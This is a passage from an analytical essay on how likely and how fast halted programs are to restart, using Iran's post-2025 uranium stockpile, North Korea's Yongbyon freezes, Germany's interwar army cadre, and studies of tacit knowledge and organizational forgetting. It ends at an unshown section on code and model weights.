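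Part of the disagreement may come from averaging countries with different aims. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, separated governments that were racing for a bomb from those with restrained programs. He measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010, and compared the change after one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in similar pairs. The rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 percent closer for at least six years when the program was restrained, but 10 to 32 percent further apart when the government was racing for a bomb. He also found that restrained programs led to fewer international crises, while racing governments faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

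This design handles the selection problem better than a simple correlation because lasting differences between pairs of countries cancel out. It cannot fully rule out that a change of policy produced both the plant and the new voting pattern. Voting at the UN is also very different from deciding to build a bomb. Still, similar plants were associated with opposite outcomes depending on the owner's aims, which is a good reason not to predict behavior from equipment alone.

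Fuhrmann thinks an unarmed country can gain influence by threatening to build weapons, by threatening to build and then use them, or by leaving others unsure whether it already has some. His chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that his country would arm if anyone attacked it. Such a threat also needs an implied promise not to arm if left alone. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) argues that there is a "sweet spot" for extracting concessions from Washington, where a country has enough capacity to make its threat believable but not so much that its promise is doubted. His evidence comes from case studies, so there is no effect size to compare with the statistical work. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

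Iran has since been a hard test of these theories. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) traces its behavior after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. At first the prospect of a larger Iranian program probably helped restrain the United States. In 2024 Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build a weapon if Israel crossed certain lines. Israel crossed most of them, but Iran did not rush to build a bomb. Its scientists quietly worked on computer modeling, explosives and metallurgy that would shorten the remaining work, and this research became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

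The article argues that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions for success: the means to make bomb fuel, high stakes and a program not unambiguously aimed at weapons. The third is doubtful, because *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) describes it as being able to reassure others, and Iran plainly failed to reassure Israel. But if analysts can tell only after an attack whether the reassurance worked, the theory is not much use for predicting one. It matters more for the question of resumption that Iran, under pressure, shortened its breakout time but neither gave up its capacity nor used it to build a weapon.

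### Japan

Japan is the best counterexample to the idea that latent capacity eventually gets used, because it has left its own unused for about fifty years. It has a motive to build nuclear weapons, since its neighbors China, Russia and North Korea all have them. Some Japanese officials have also understood the value of having the capacity. Fuhrmann quotes a former defense minister calling it a "tacit nuclear deterrent".

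Large capacity can stay unused for decades, as it has in Japan, but one country's record is weaker evidence about the odds of breakout than it seems. A country with a constant 2 percent chance of breaking out each year would have a 36 percent chance of going fifty years without doing so, so Japan's record is quite compatible with that rate. Even at 6 percent a year, the chance of no breakout in fifty years would be about 5 percent. Over ten years, a yearly chance of 2 percent adds up to an 18 percent chance of breakout, and a yearly chance of 6 percent adds up to 46 percent.

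The chance is unlikely to have been constant. Japan's restraint may depend on its American security guarantee. Fuhrmann also quotes an unnamed official in Japan's defense ministry who thought the country would begin work on nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. No missile has, so the past fifty years do not show what Japan would do after such a strike.

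### An organization that did not want to stop

Japan chose its restraint, whereas an organization halted against its will was already doing the forbidden activity and would have continued. Such an organization is therefore more like the 22 countries with military plants than the nine without. Of those 22, 45 percent armed, and the share is 50 percent among countries that could make at least one bomb's worth of material. Roughly even odds of resumption over the life of the capacity is thus a more defensible starting estimate than one in three.

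It is only a starting point, because most of those governments were never ordered to stop. Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded when each plant operated but not why it closed, so their data cannot give a rate for halted programs. The closest cases in the nuclear record are North Korea and Iran. North Korea restarted after both the 1994 freeze and the later disablement. Iran halted its weapons program and two decades later, in 2024, moved closer to a weapon without building one. Two famous cases are too few for a rate, and programs that stopped quietly and stayed stopped attract less attention.

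A firm or an agency could be more or less likely to resume than a country. A principal can dismiss managers or cut off their budget, and nobody has that authority over a government. But a government that breaks out risks sanctions or war, while a firm that restarts a production line may risk only a fine. If the fine is smaller than the profit, the risk of resumption is probably higher than the nuclear record suggests.

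The inclination to restart also depends on events, as the Japanese official's remark shows. A principal can identify events that would make a restart attractive to the halted organization, such as a rival launching the product the organization had to abandon, and judge how likely each is. If a rival's launch is due in six months, the principal should expect the pressure to restart to peak then, even if the first months of the halt have been calm.

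## Stockpiles and equipment

A halted organization can move only as fast as its remaining stocks and equipment allow, however strong the pressure to restart. In uranium enrichment, a stock of enriched uranium represents work already done, and the equipment determines how fast the remaining work can go. Iran and North Korea are useful cases because both lost much of their equipment but kept much of their stock.

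### What the strikes on Iran removed

The number of centrifuges at a plant can be a poor guide to how much highly enriched uranium it produces. Before June 2025 Iran had 126 cascades of centrifuges installed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Of these, 102 were in one underground hall at Natanz and only 16 were at Fordow, a plant dug into a mountain. Fordow made 166 of the 185 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran produced in its last full quarter of operation, partly because it was supplied with uranium already enriched to 20 percent.

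Israeli and American bombs destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be running. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security put the loss at nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought it extremely unlikely that any centrifuges at those sites had survived.

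The uranium probably suffered much less damage. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day the attacks began, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 184.1 to 20 percent and 6,024.4 to 5 percent, all in gas form. With further enrichment, the 60 percent material alone would be enough for about ten bombs. Iran kept it in small canisters that are easy to move, and told the agency during the attacks that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Iran stored much of the 60 percent material in tunnels at Isfahan, where American missiles hit only the entrances. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that the storage areas were too deep for even the largest bunker-busting bomb.

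Estimates that CSIS published soon after the strikes make it possible to separate what the stock and the plant each contribute. They all end at enough material for one bomb:

| | Plant already installed | Plant must be rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent stock available | 5 to 10 days | 1 to 3 months |
| Only low-enriched uranium left | 1 to 2 months | at least 6 to 12 months |

Losing either the plant or the stock would delay Iran by a few weeks to three months, but losing both would delay it by at least half a year. The combined delay is so long because a stock partly makes up for missing machines. With the 60 percent uranium, Iran would need only nine cascades, which crews could install in about six weeks. Without it, Iran would need 15 to 20 and would probably have to manufacture more centrifuges first. CSIS calls any such estimate highly speculative, so the pattern is more reliable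 than the exact numbers.

In July 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex near Natanz. He replied that this would mean nothing without the uranium, and said "We follow the material" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). That reasoning is sound if "the material" includes the six tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent. A large enough working plant could enrich that uranium further and produce enough for a bomb in a month or two.

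### One week or one year

Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence thought Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. After the strikes, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme* (May 2026), based on anonymous sources, reported that the estimate had not changed since, despite two months of a new war. Israel and the United States had begun that war on February 28, and their attacks mostly hit conventional military targets. About 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent remained unaccounted for, and Reuters inferred that a significant further delay might require destroying or removing it.

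Six days before that war began, the White House envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was about one week away, meaning a week from having enough enriched uranium for at least one bomb, the Washington Times (2026) reported. The intelligence estimate also included the months of work needed to turn that material into a weapon.

The end points explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. A week is about right for the enrichment alone, if the cascades are already installed and the uranium is on hand. Iran's known plants were in ruins, so Witkoff's figure is right only if Iran had a secret plant ready to run. The Arms Control Association gives a breakout time of "only weeks" even in its worst case, a small hidden site that already holds advanced centrifuges and uranium enriched to 60 percent.

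Breakout could also end in a device that needs no further enrichment. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in Scientific American's *U.S.’s and Israel’s war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain*, said the 60 percent stock could already make several explosive devices with significant yields. In the same article, Ian Stewart of the Middlebury Institute said Iran could not quickly acquire nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because Lyman was describing what the material allows, while Stewart was describing a damaged program whose leaders seemed in no hurry to rebuild it.

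Estimates of how far the strikes set Iran back are just as hard to compare. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, lists three: the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore its capabilities in 3 to 4 months, the CIA thought a first warhead would take at least 12 to 24 months, and some outside experts said 8 to 12 months. The US director of national intelligence said rebuilding the three bombed sites would take years. That may well be true, but Iran could enrich the stock it already has in a much smaller plant, without rebuilding those sites.

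### A stock that nobody can count

Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching because its plants are damaged, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. UN resolutions requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment came back into force in September 2025, though Iran considers them void. The IAEA cannot tell whether Iran has complied.

Inspections ended when the bombing began on June 13, 2025. That September Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return, then terminated it in November. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, and the new war then interrupted their visits. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter to November 2026.

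The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). By November 2026, it had been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months. The strikes may therefore have reduced the safety margin even though they lengthened breakout time. Just before the strikes, Iran was a week or two from having enough material for a bomb, but inspectors had regular access to Natanz and Fordow and would have noticed an attempt to produce it.

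Spies and satellites can fill some of the gap. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in satellite images, but it could not check what the vehicles were doing. Some American officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, argue that the nuclear threat has shrunk anyway because strikes have wrecked Iran's air defenses, according to i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign*. Weaker air defenses do shorten the last part of response time, which is spent stopping a restart, if the attackers know where to aim.

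Because the uranium is missing, breakout time can also only be estimated as a range. On the CSIS figures, Iran is one to three months from a bomb's worth of material if it can reach its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, and at least six to twelve months if it cannot. A midpoint of about five or six months would be wrong in either case, and an inspection schedule based on it would miss a restart if Iran can reach the stock, which is when speed matters most. Until someone counts the stock, outsiders have to plan for one to three months.

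The limited evidence points toward the short end of the range but is not conclusive. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western powers believe most of the 60 percent uranium is intact. Grossi said in March 2026 that more than half was at Isfahan, and suggested that canisters at the other two sites were damaged or under rubble. PISM concluded from satellite images taken around that time that Iran had not recovered any. By contrast, Yeung (2026) reports in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* that Israel believes Iran has stored part of the uranium in Pickaxe Mountain, along with advanced centrifuges. PISM also points out that even a successful raid on Isfahan might leave Iran with enough for three or four warheads, plus more than eight tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

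The number of surviving centrifuges is equally uncertain. Since February 2021, inspectors have not seen the workshops that make them, and Iran was known to produce centrifuges faster than it installed them.

Diplomacy has not reopened the sites. The IAEA said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). The war resumed on July 7. In September the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure, so the response after detection can be slow as well.

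By November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about a fourth enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, the day the bombing started, and have never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network that held much of the 60 percent stock. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it there, but describes the tunnels as heavily damaged. Witkoff's estimate of a week would be about right if the plant has working cascades and the stock is nearby, but if it is an empty hall, Iran still has to build a plant somewhere.

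Iran's position has since hardened. In mid-November a deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Stephen N R also notes that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move toward a bomb. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad. On December 6 Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

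### Yongbyon under seal

North Korea's halts were negotiated, so inspectors knew what was on the site and where. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea shut down the small reactor at Yongbyon, the reprocessing plant and the plant that made reactor fuel, and stopped building two much larger reactors. Crews sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters. The rods held enough plutonium for around five bombs, and they stayed on the same site as the reprocessing plant, which could extract it.

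North Korea reversed the eight-year freeze within weeks. Workers broke the seals in late December 2002, and the inspectors left on the 31st. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June, and when Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, his hosts showed him an empty storage pond. The country had apparently obtained several bombs' worth of plutonium in about six months. None of it came from the restarted reactor, which could make only about one bomb's worth a year.

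The two larger reactors would have made many times as much plutonium as the small one, but they stood unfinished and deteriorated during the freeze, and North Korea eventually abandoned them. In the long run, losing them probably limited its arsenal more than the seals did, although nobody had removed anything from the reactors.

### What disablement bought

Christopher Hill's target for the disablement work that began in November 2007 was that restarting the three plants would take at least a year. American specialists supervised North Korean crews as they worked through an agreed list of 11 steps. The crews stored most of the parts they removed instead of destroying them.

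| Plant | Main disablement steps | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | Remove the tanks that dissolve uranium ore concentrate, the conversion and casting furnaces, and the lathes; disable the unused fuel rods | By November 2010 the building housed a centrifuge plant |
| Reactor | Cut the secondary cooling pipes; strip the inside of the cooling tower; unload about 8,000 fuel rods; remove the control-rod drives | Running again by about the end of August 2013 |
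| Reprocessing | Cut two of four steam lines; remove the drives of the fuel-cutting machines; disable the crane and doors that bring fuel in | North Korea announced a restart on April 25, 2009 |

By the summer of 2008 the crews had finished eight of the steps, but they were still unloading the reactor and had not finished removing its control-rod drives or dealing with the unused fuel. Hecker's range of 6 to 18 months had allowed for unfinished work.

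North Korea suspended the work that August in a dispute over being on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it began putting equipment back and had inspectors remove the seals from the reprocessing plant, then resumed disablement in October, after Washington took it off the list. It ended disablement for good in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch. Inspectors left on April 16, and nine days later North Korea announced that it was reprocessing again. It later said it had finished the rods by the end of August. Outsiders could not check the dates, but if they are right, a plant that analysts had expected to take months to restore was running again in less than two weeks. The crews' practice the previous September may have helped.

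The reactor took longer. North Korea left it idle until April 2013, when it announced a restart, and satellite images showed steam at the site by the end of August. Those five months are slightly below the bottom of Hecker's range, but he was estimating the time to regain full plutonium output, not just to restart the reactor. The four idle years before the announcement do not show how much time the repairs required, because North Korea may have had other priorities.

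The steps at the reactor therefore caused the longest delay, perhaps several months. To restart it, engineers had to restore cooling, because the pipes had been cut, and find fresh fuel, because the core had been unloaded. Removing the furnaces from the fuel plant should have made finding that fuel very slow. But North Korea still had around 14,000 unused rods, more than a full load, although most were meant for one of the abandoned reactors and needed reworking. Because the crews left those rods usable, removing the furnaces delayed a restart much less than it could have.

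Unloading the used fuel slowed the reactor's return, but it also moved plutonium from the core to a storage pond, ready for a reprocessing plant that was much easier to restart. North Korea extracted perhaps one or two bombs' worth of plutonium from those rods in 2009. Because nobody took the rods out of the country, unloading them shortened the breakout time to separated plutonium, even though it lengthened the time to a running reactor.

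North Korea's demolition of the Yongbyon cooling tower in June 2008 was mostly symbolic, because crews had already removed the parts that did the cooling. The changes at the reprocessing plant were less visible but apparently added little more to the time needed to restart the site.

When Hecker returned in November 2010, his hosts showed him about 2,000 centrifuges in the fuel fabrication building. They said they had begun installing them in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. Removing the building's old furnaces had slowed one route to a bomb, but it had also left an empty hall that could be used for another, on a guarded site with nuclear staff.

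## Staff, records and know-how

North Korea could turn an empty hall at Yongbyon into a centrifuge plant because it still had people who knew how to install and run the machines. A government can often buy or build equipment within months, but an engineer may have needed ten years to learn how to make a difficult process work. People with this knowledge are also hard to count. Inspectors can weigh and seal a canister of uranium, but they can't tell from the names and job titles on a payroll who knows why the castings keep cracking. They would also struggle to distinguish a warhead designer who now teaches at a university from other physics teachers.

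How much time a principal gains by dismissing staff depends on whether anyone is left to teach. Suppose a laboratory needs 80 experienced engineers to resume, and each can bring one newcomer up to standard in a year. The number of engineers then doubles every year:

restart time = training time × log₂(staff needed ÷ staff kept)

The laboratory needs one year to restart with 40 engineers left, two years with 20, three with 10, and four with 5. Each halving of the staff adds only one year, so dismissing most of a team delays a restart less than one would expect from the number dismissed. The formula doesn't apply once the last expert has gone, because newcomers must then learn from documents and their own mistakes. It also treats experts as interchangeable, which they often aren't.

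### Iran's halted weapons project

In the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003, mainly because of international pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. A footnote defined the program as warhead work plus any secret conversion and enrichment of uranium. This definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which resumed in January 2006.

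The agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council also had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole program. The agencies thought Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option of building a bomb, and that any decision to give up that goal would be "inherently reversible".

In early 2018 Israeli agents took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files from an archive in a warehouse outside Tehran. Israeli officials estimated that this was a fifth of the collection. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) describe what those officials showed them. Under a project called AMAD, Iran had planned to make five warheads. The 2003 order closed the large, recognizable facilities, but the project's leaders decided to continue research on the remaining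 technical gaps, openly where they had a civilian explanation and secretly where they had none.

FDD's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018) quotes minutes from some of the eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which officials planned this split. One defense ministry official said the number of personnel "will not decrease". Another participant defined open work as anything they could explain as part of something else. The officials sorted tasks partly by whether the work would leave radioactive traces, because inspectors had recently found such traces at other Iranian sites.

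In 2011, in a passage that FDD reproduces, the IAEA reported that Iranian staff had stayed on after a "halt order" to document what their projects had achieved. Workers then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Iran had therefore removed much of what an inspector could swab for uranium, but kept the records and the staff.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without coordination. These included computer modeling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, which the agency considered incomplete and fragmented. The agency had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009. Iran denied that the AMAD weapons program had ever existed.

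Most of these findings are compatible. The American agencies, the IAEA and the Israeli officials all thought a large, organized project ended in late 2003, and an organization can end a project and keep its team. The main conflict is over the research that followed. The American footnote includes secret work on warhead design in its definition of the program, so if Iran carried out the plan in the minutes, the program had not fully halted. For this reason, FDD concludes that the 2007 estimate was wrong. Arnold and colleagues also describe the later research as coordinated, which contradicts the IAEA.

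The minutes are better evidence of what officials intended than of what they did. FDD also cites a planning document, reportedly from 2007, which proposes four more years of work on neutron sources and recommends hiring people who had done the earlier calculations. But the archive largely ends in the mid-2000s, and Iran calls it a fabrication. Arnold and colleagues found it convincing but could not authenticate it. The agencies were probably right about the main project but too confident about the research, and the two bodies with only moderate confidence probably made the best judgment.

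How much the staff already knew matters more for breakout time. In 2015 the IAEA thought that Iran had not got beyond feasibility studies and some relevant skills. The archive indicates that by 2003 Iran had finished a warhead design and was preparing to manufacture it, though it had hardly any centrifuges running. It had also dug a tunnel at the Parchin military site for shaping uranium parts. Israel and the United States knew about the tunnel but not its purpose. Outsiders had therefore underestimated Iran's latent capacity for about 15 years, even though inspectors could measure its declared uranium to the kilogram during that time.

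Israeli officials also estimated that about 70 percent of AMAD's staff had moved to SPND, a defense research organization under the same leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. By the doubling rule, a team at 70 percent of its former strength needs only about half a training period to recover. But the estimate did not come from the archive, and nobody outside Israeli intelligence appears to have checked it. Staff who moved to SPND may also not have continued doing nuclear work. After 15 years, many of the original staff would have been near retirement or out of practice.

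### What killing the scientists did

Israel has tried to remove this expertise by killing the people who have it. In 2010 assassins killed Majid Shahriari, who had worked on neutron measurements for AMAD, and nearly killed his colleague Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani that same day. Abbasi-Davani became head of Iran's atomic energy organization within months. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh with a remote-controlled machine gun in November 2020, and five months later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

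In June 2025 Israel killed Abbasi-Davani and at least a dozen other scientists, including Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, who appears in archive photographs of an X-ray test at Parchin in the early 2000s. Iran Watch expects Iran to struggle to staff a revived program, partly because Israel has reportedly threatened to kill the replacements. INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute, found that Iran's extensive knowledge of how to make centrifuges remained intact.

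Both assessments are plausible. Iran had been building centrifuges by the thousand until the month of the attack, so a large workforce had recent practice. Far fewer people had worked on warheads, and the main project had stopped 22 years earlier. Killing a dozen senior people should therefore slow warhead work much more than enrichment.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for that delay. American intelligence added roughly six months to its estimate for a complete weapon after the June strikes, but that covers the damage to laboratories and centrifuge halls as well as the deaths. If the Israeli estimate is right, the 2018 raid left Iran with four-fifths of the archive. A younger physicist with those files would not need to repeat many of the experiments, but would probably still repeat some of the mistakes.

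If replacements are threatened, some physicists will refuse the job, but others may become more willing to build a bomb, as Hymans thinks Iraqi scientists did after Israel bombed their reactor in 1981.

### The army of 100,000

The German army after the First World War is a classic case of an organization that kept its experts so that it could grow again. The Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It abolished conscription, banned tanks and military aircraft, and dissolved the General Staff, the trained planners who had run the war. It also required privates to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany could not build up a trained reserve by passing large numbers of men through the ranks.

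The long service terms worked as intended, but they also gave Germany an unusually professional army. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, chose his officers from a much larger wartime corps, favoring men with staff training. He had soldiers learn the duties of the rank above their own, so that a sergeant could later lead a platoon. The General Staff's work continued, in breach of the treaty, in an office called the Truppenamt, or Troop Office. Its officers planned operations, studied foreign armies and trained their successors in courses with a different name. Several hundred officers also wrote up the lessons of the war, much as AMAD's staff later recorded their results.

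Hitler took power in January 1933 and that December approved a peacetime army of 300,000. In March 1935 he brought back conscription and announced 36 divisions, compared with the ten allowed by the Treaty of Versailles. When Germany mobilized in 1939, the army had about 3.7 million men in roughly 100 divisions. In under seven years it had grown to 37 times the treaty limit of 100,000 men, doubling about every 15 months on average.

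The cadre made this growth possible but did not cause it, and could not have achieved it alone. The army needed conscription to supply recruits and factories to make weapons that Germany had not been allowed to have. It also took in tens of thousands of militarized police who already had some training. Military spending rose from around 1 percent of national income to nearly 20 percent by 1938. A few hundred Germans had kept up some of the banned skills at secret tank and flying schools in the Soviet Union, but they could not equip an army.

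The expansion also depended on other governments allowing it. Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927. Britain, France and Italy protested in 1935, when Hitler announced conscription, but did not intervene. Two months after the protest, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy.

Versailles left Germany with a lasting shortage of trained men, which the cadre could not quickly fix. Most men born between 1901 and 1913 had no military training, and Germans called these age groups the "white years". In 1939 the army had to fill many of its reserve divisions with veterans of the First World War, some of them in their forties. Its commanders were dissatisfied with the troops' performance in Poland and spent the following winter retraining them. The treaty barely damaged the army's ability to plan and lead, however.

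### Could the bomb be uninvented?

Seeckt's officers practiced their profession every day. Know-how may disappear if nobody practices it, and the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that even the know-how for making nuclear weapons could be lost this way. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection that includes their joint study, MacKenzie distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in libraries, from tacit knowledge. The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, since few riders could write adequate instructions. Tacit knowledge has to pass from one person to another, so it is lost if a generation passes without successors.

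They argue that building a bomb depends to a surprising degree on tacit knowledge. If all work stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), engineers with complete drawings would have to reinvent the weapons rather than just copy them. That would take much longer and give other countries more chance to notice.

The first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Its founders thought the science was nearly complete and the design work would be easy. The original plan was for a staff of 43. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory also had to purify plutonium, but largely because supposedly simple engineering turned out to be hard. For example, the designers had assumed the military could supply a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was suitable, so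 they had to develop one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, who insisted that computer models had not replaced judgment. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most.

The third body of evidence is how slowly other countries copied the bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium, which weakens this evidence.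 A country that already had the plutonium might have copied the bomb considerably faster.

MacKenzie concedes three further points. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, so a new program would not face the doubts that held back some of the early ones. Useful tacit knowledge also survives elsewhere, for instance among reactor engineers, who handle the same metals, and makers of armor-piercing weapons, who shape explosions. And all well-documented programs aimed for a sophisticated arsenal, so nobody knows how much skill a crude bomb would need. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that someone with the nuclear material could make a bomb using kitchen mixing bowls and plastic explosive. He later coauthored a more cautious analysis, which stressed that even well-described procedures would probably go wrong when inexperienced people tried them.

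Another objection comes from an American experiment in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design. But the experiment tested only the part of the job that can be written down, because the physicists never had to cast the metal or build the device.

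The argument therefore supports the claim that breakout would take longer after a long halt, but not that the capability would be lost permanently. Ritchie (2023) takes a similar view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and public meaning.

Staff may also fail to notice how much they have forgotten. The United States stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958. Some senior designers left, and those who remained trusted their computer models more and more, according to MacKenzie's interviewees. A test after the pause showed that the models had badly underestimated how aging affected some warheads. A halted organization could underestimate how long it would take to restart for the same reason.

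### The case of Fogbank

The United States had a smaller version of the problem when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. It had made the material in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was preparing to refurbish the warheads, it recognized that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make more. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the difficulties cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008.

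The auditors also wrote that the agency had kept few records and that nearly all the staff with production experience had retired or left. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, NNSA denied having lost the knowledge but acknowledged that retirements had made the capability harder to recreate.

Poor management accounts for at least part of the delay. NNSA had identified Fogbank as one of the program's highest risks and had a sensible plan to build the new plant early, practice in an existing pilot plant, and consider a substitute material. But it opened the new plant about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as planned, and developed the substitute only late in the program. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that these failures mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. A year's delay is therefore a poor measure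 of the lost knowledge, because it includes the effects of bad management and leaves out the years of work already allowed for in the original schedule.

Los Alamos later reported in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* that the new plant's first batches were faulty partly because its feed material was too clean. The old material had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records or a full set of retired experts would not necessarily have prevented the problem when production restarted.

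### How fast organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories. Workers usually need fewer hours per unit as a factory gains experience, so if the hours rise again after a slowdown, some of the experience has apparently been lost. In the standard model, a factory keeps a fixed share r of its experience each month, and new production adds to it. With no new production:

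share left after m months = rᵐ

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated r for the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated it for the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. The last column below shows what the loss would mean if each doubling of experience cut labor by 20 percent, a traditional figure for aircraft.

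| Study | Kept each month | Left after one year | Left after two years | Labor per unit after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | 75% | 3.2% | 0.1% | about 3 times as much |
| L-1011 airliner | 96% | 61% | 38% | about 17% more |

The shipyards would lose half their experience in about two and a half months, while Lockheed would take 17 months. Part of the gap may be real, since the wartime yards were hiring huge numbers of workers and changing their methods quickly, and Lockheed was an established manufacturer. But Argote and her colleagues did not find that staff turnover explained the losses.

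Differences in the data probably matter more. The shipyard estimate comes mainly from monthly output and labor, so a steel shortage that held up production could look like forgetting. Peter Thompson returned to the Liberty ships in 2007 with better data and found much slower forgetting. Benkard had the labor hours for individual aircraft. Lockheed's output fell from about 40 a year to under 10 in the late 1970s before recovering, while its total experience kept growing, which makes it easier to tell whether recent practice matters. Benkard's figure is the better starting point for a halted organization.

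Neither study covered a complete halt, and "experience" here means past production that still lowers costs, not facts that people can recall. A factory that has lost 39 percent of its experience can still build airliners, but more slowly. The model also assumes steady forgetting, but a small team can suddenly lose a critical skill when one person leaves.

The rates also apply only to skills that go unused. AMAD's staff planned to keep doing neutron research at universities, and German officers kept running exercises, so both groups would have lost know-how much more slowly than the factories did. A principal who wants know-how to decay therefore has to look at what the staff do after the halt. If chemists from a halted plant move to a permitted product that uses the same reactors and the same tricky purification step, they could return years later with their skills almost intact.

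## Code, model weights and data

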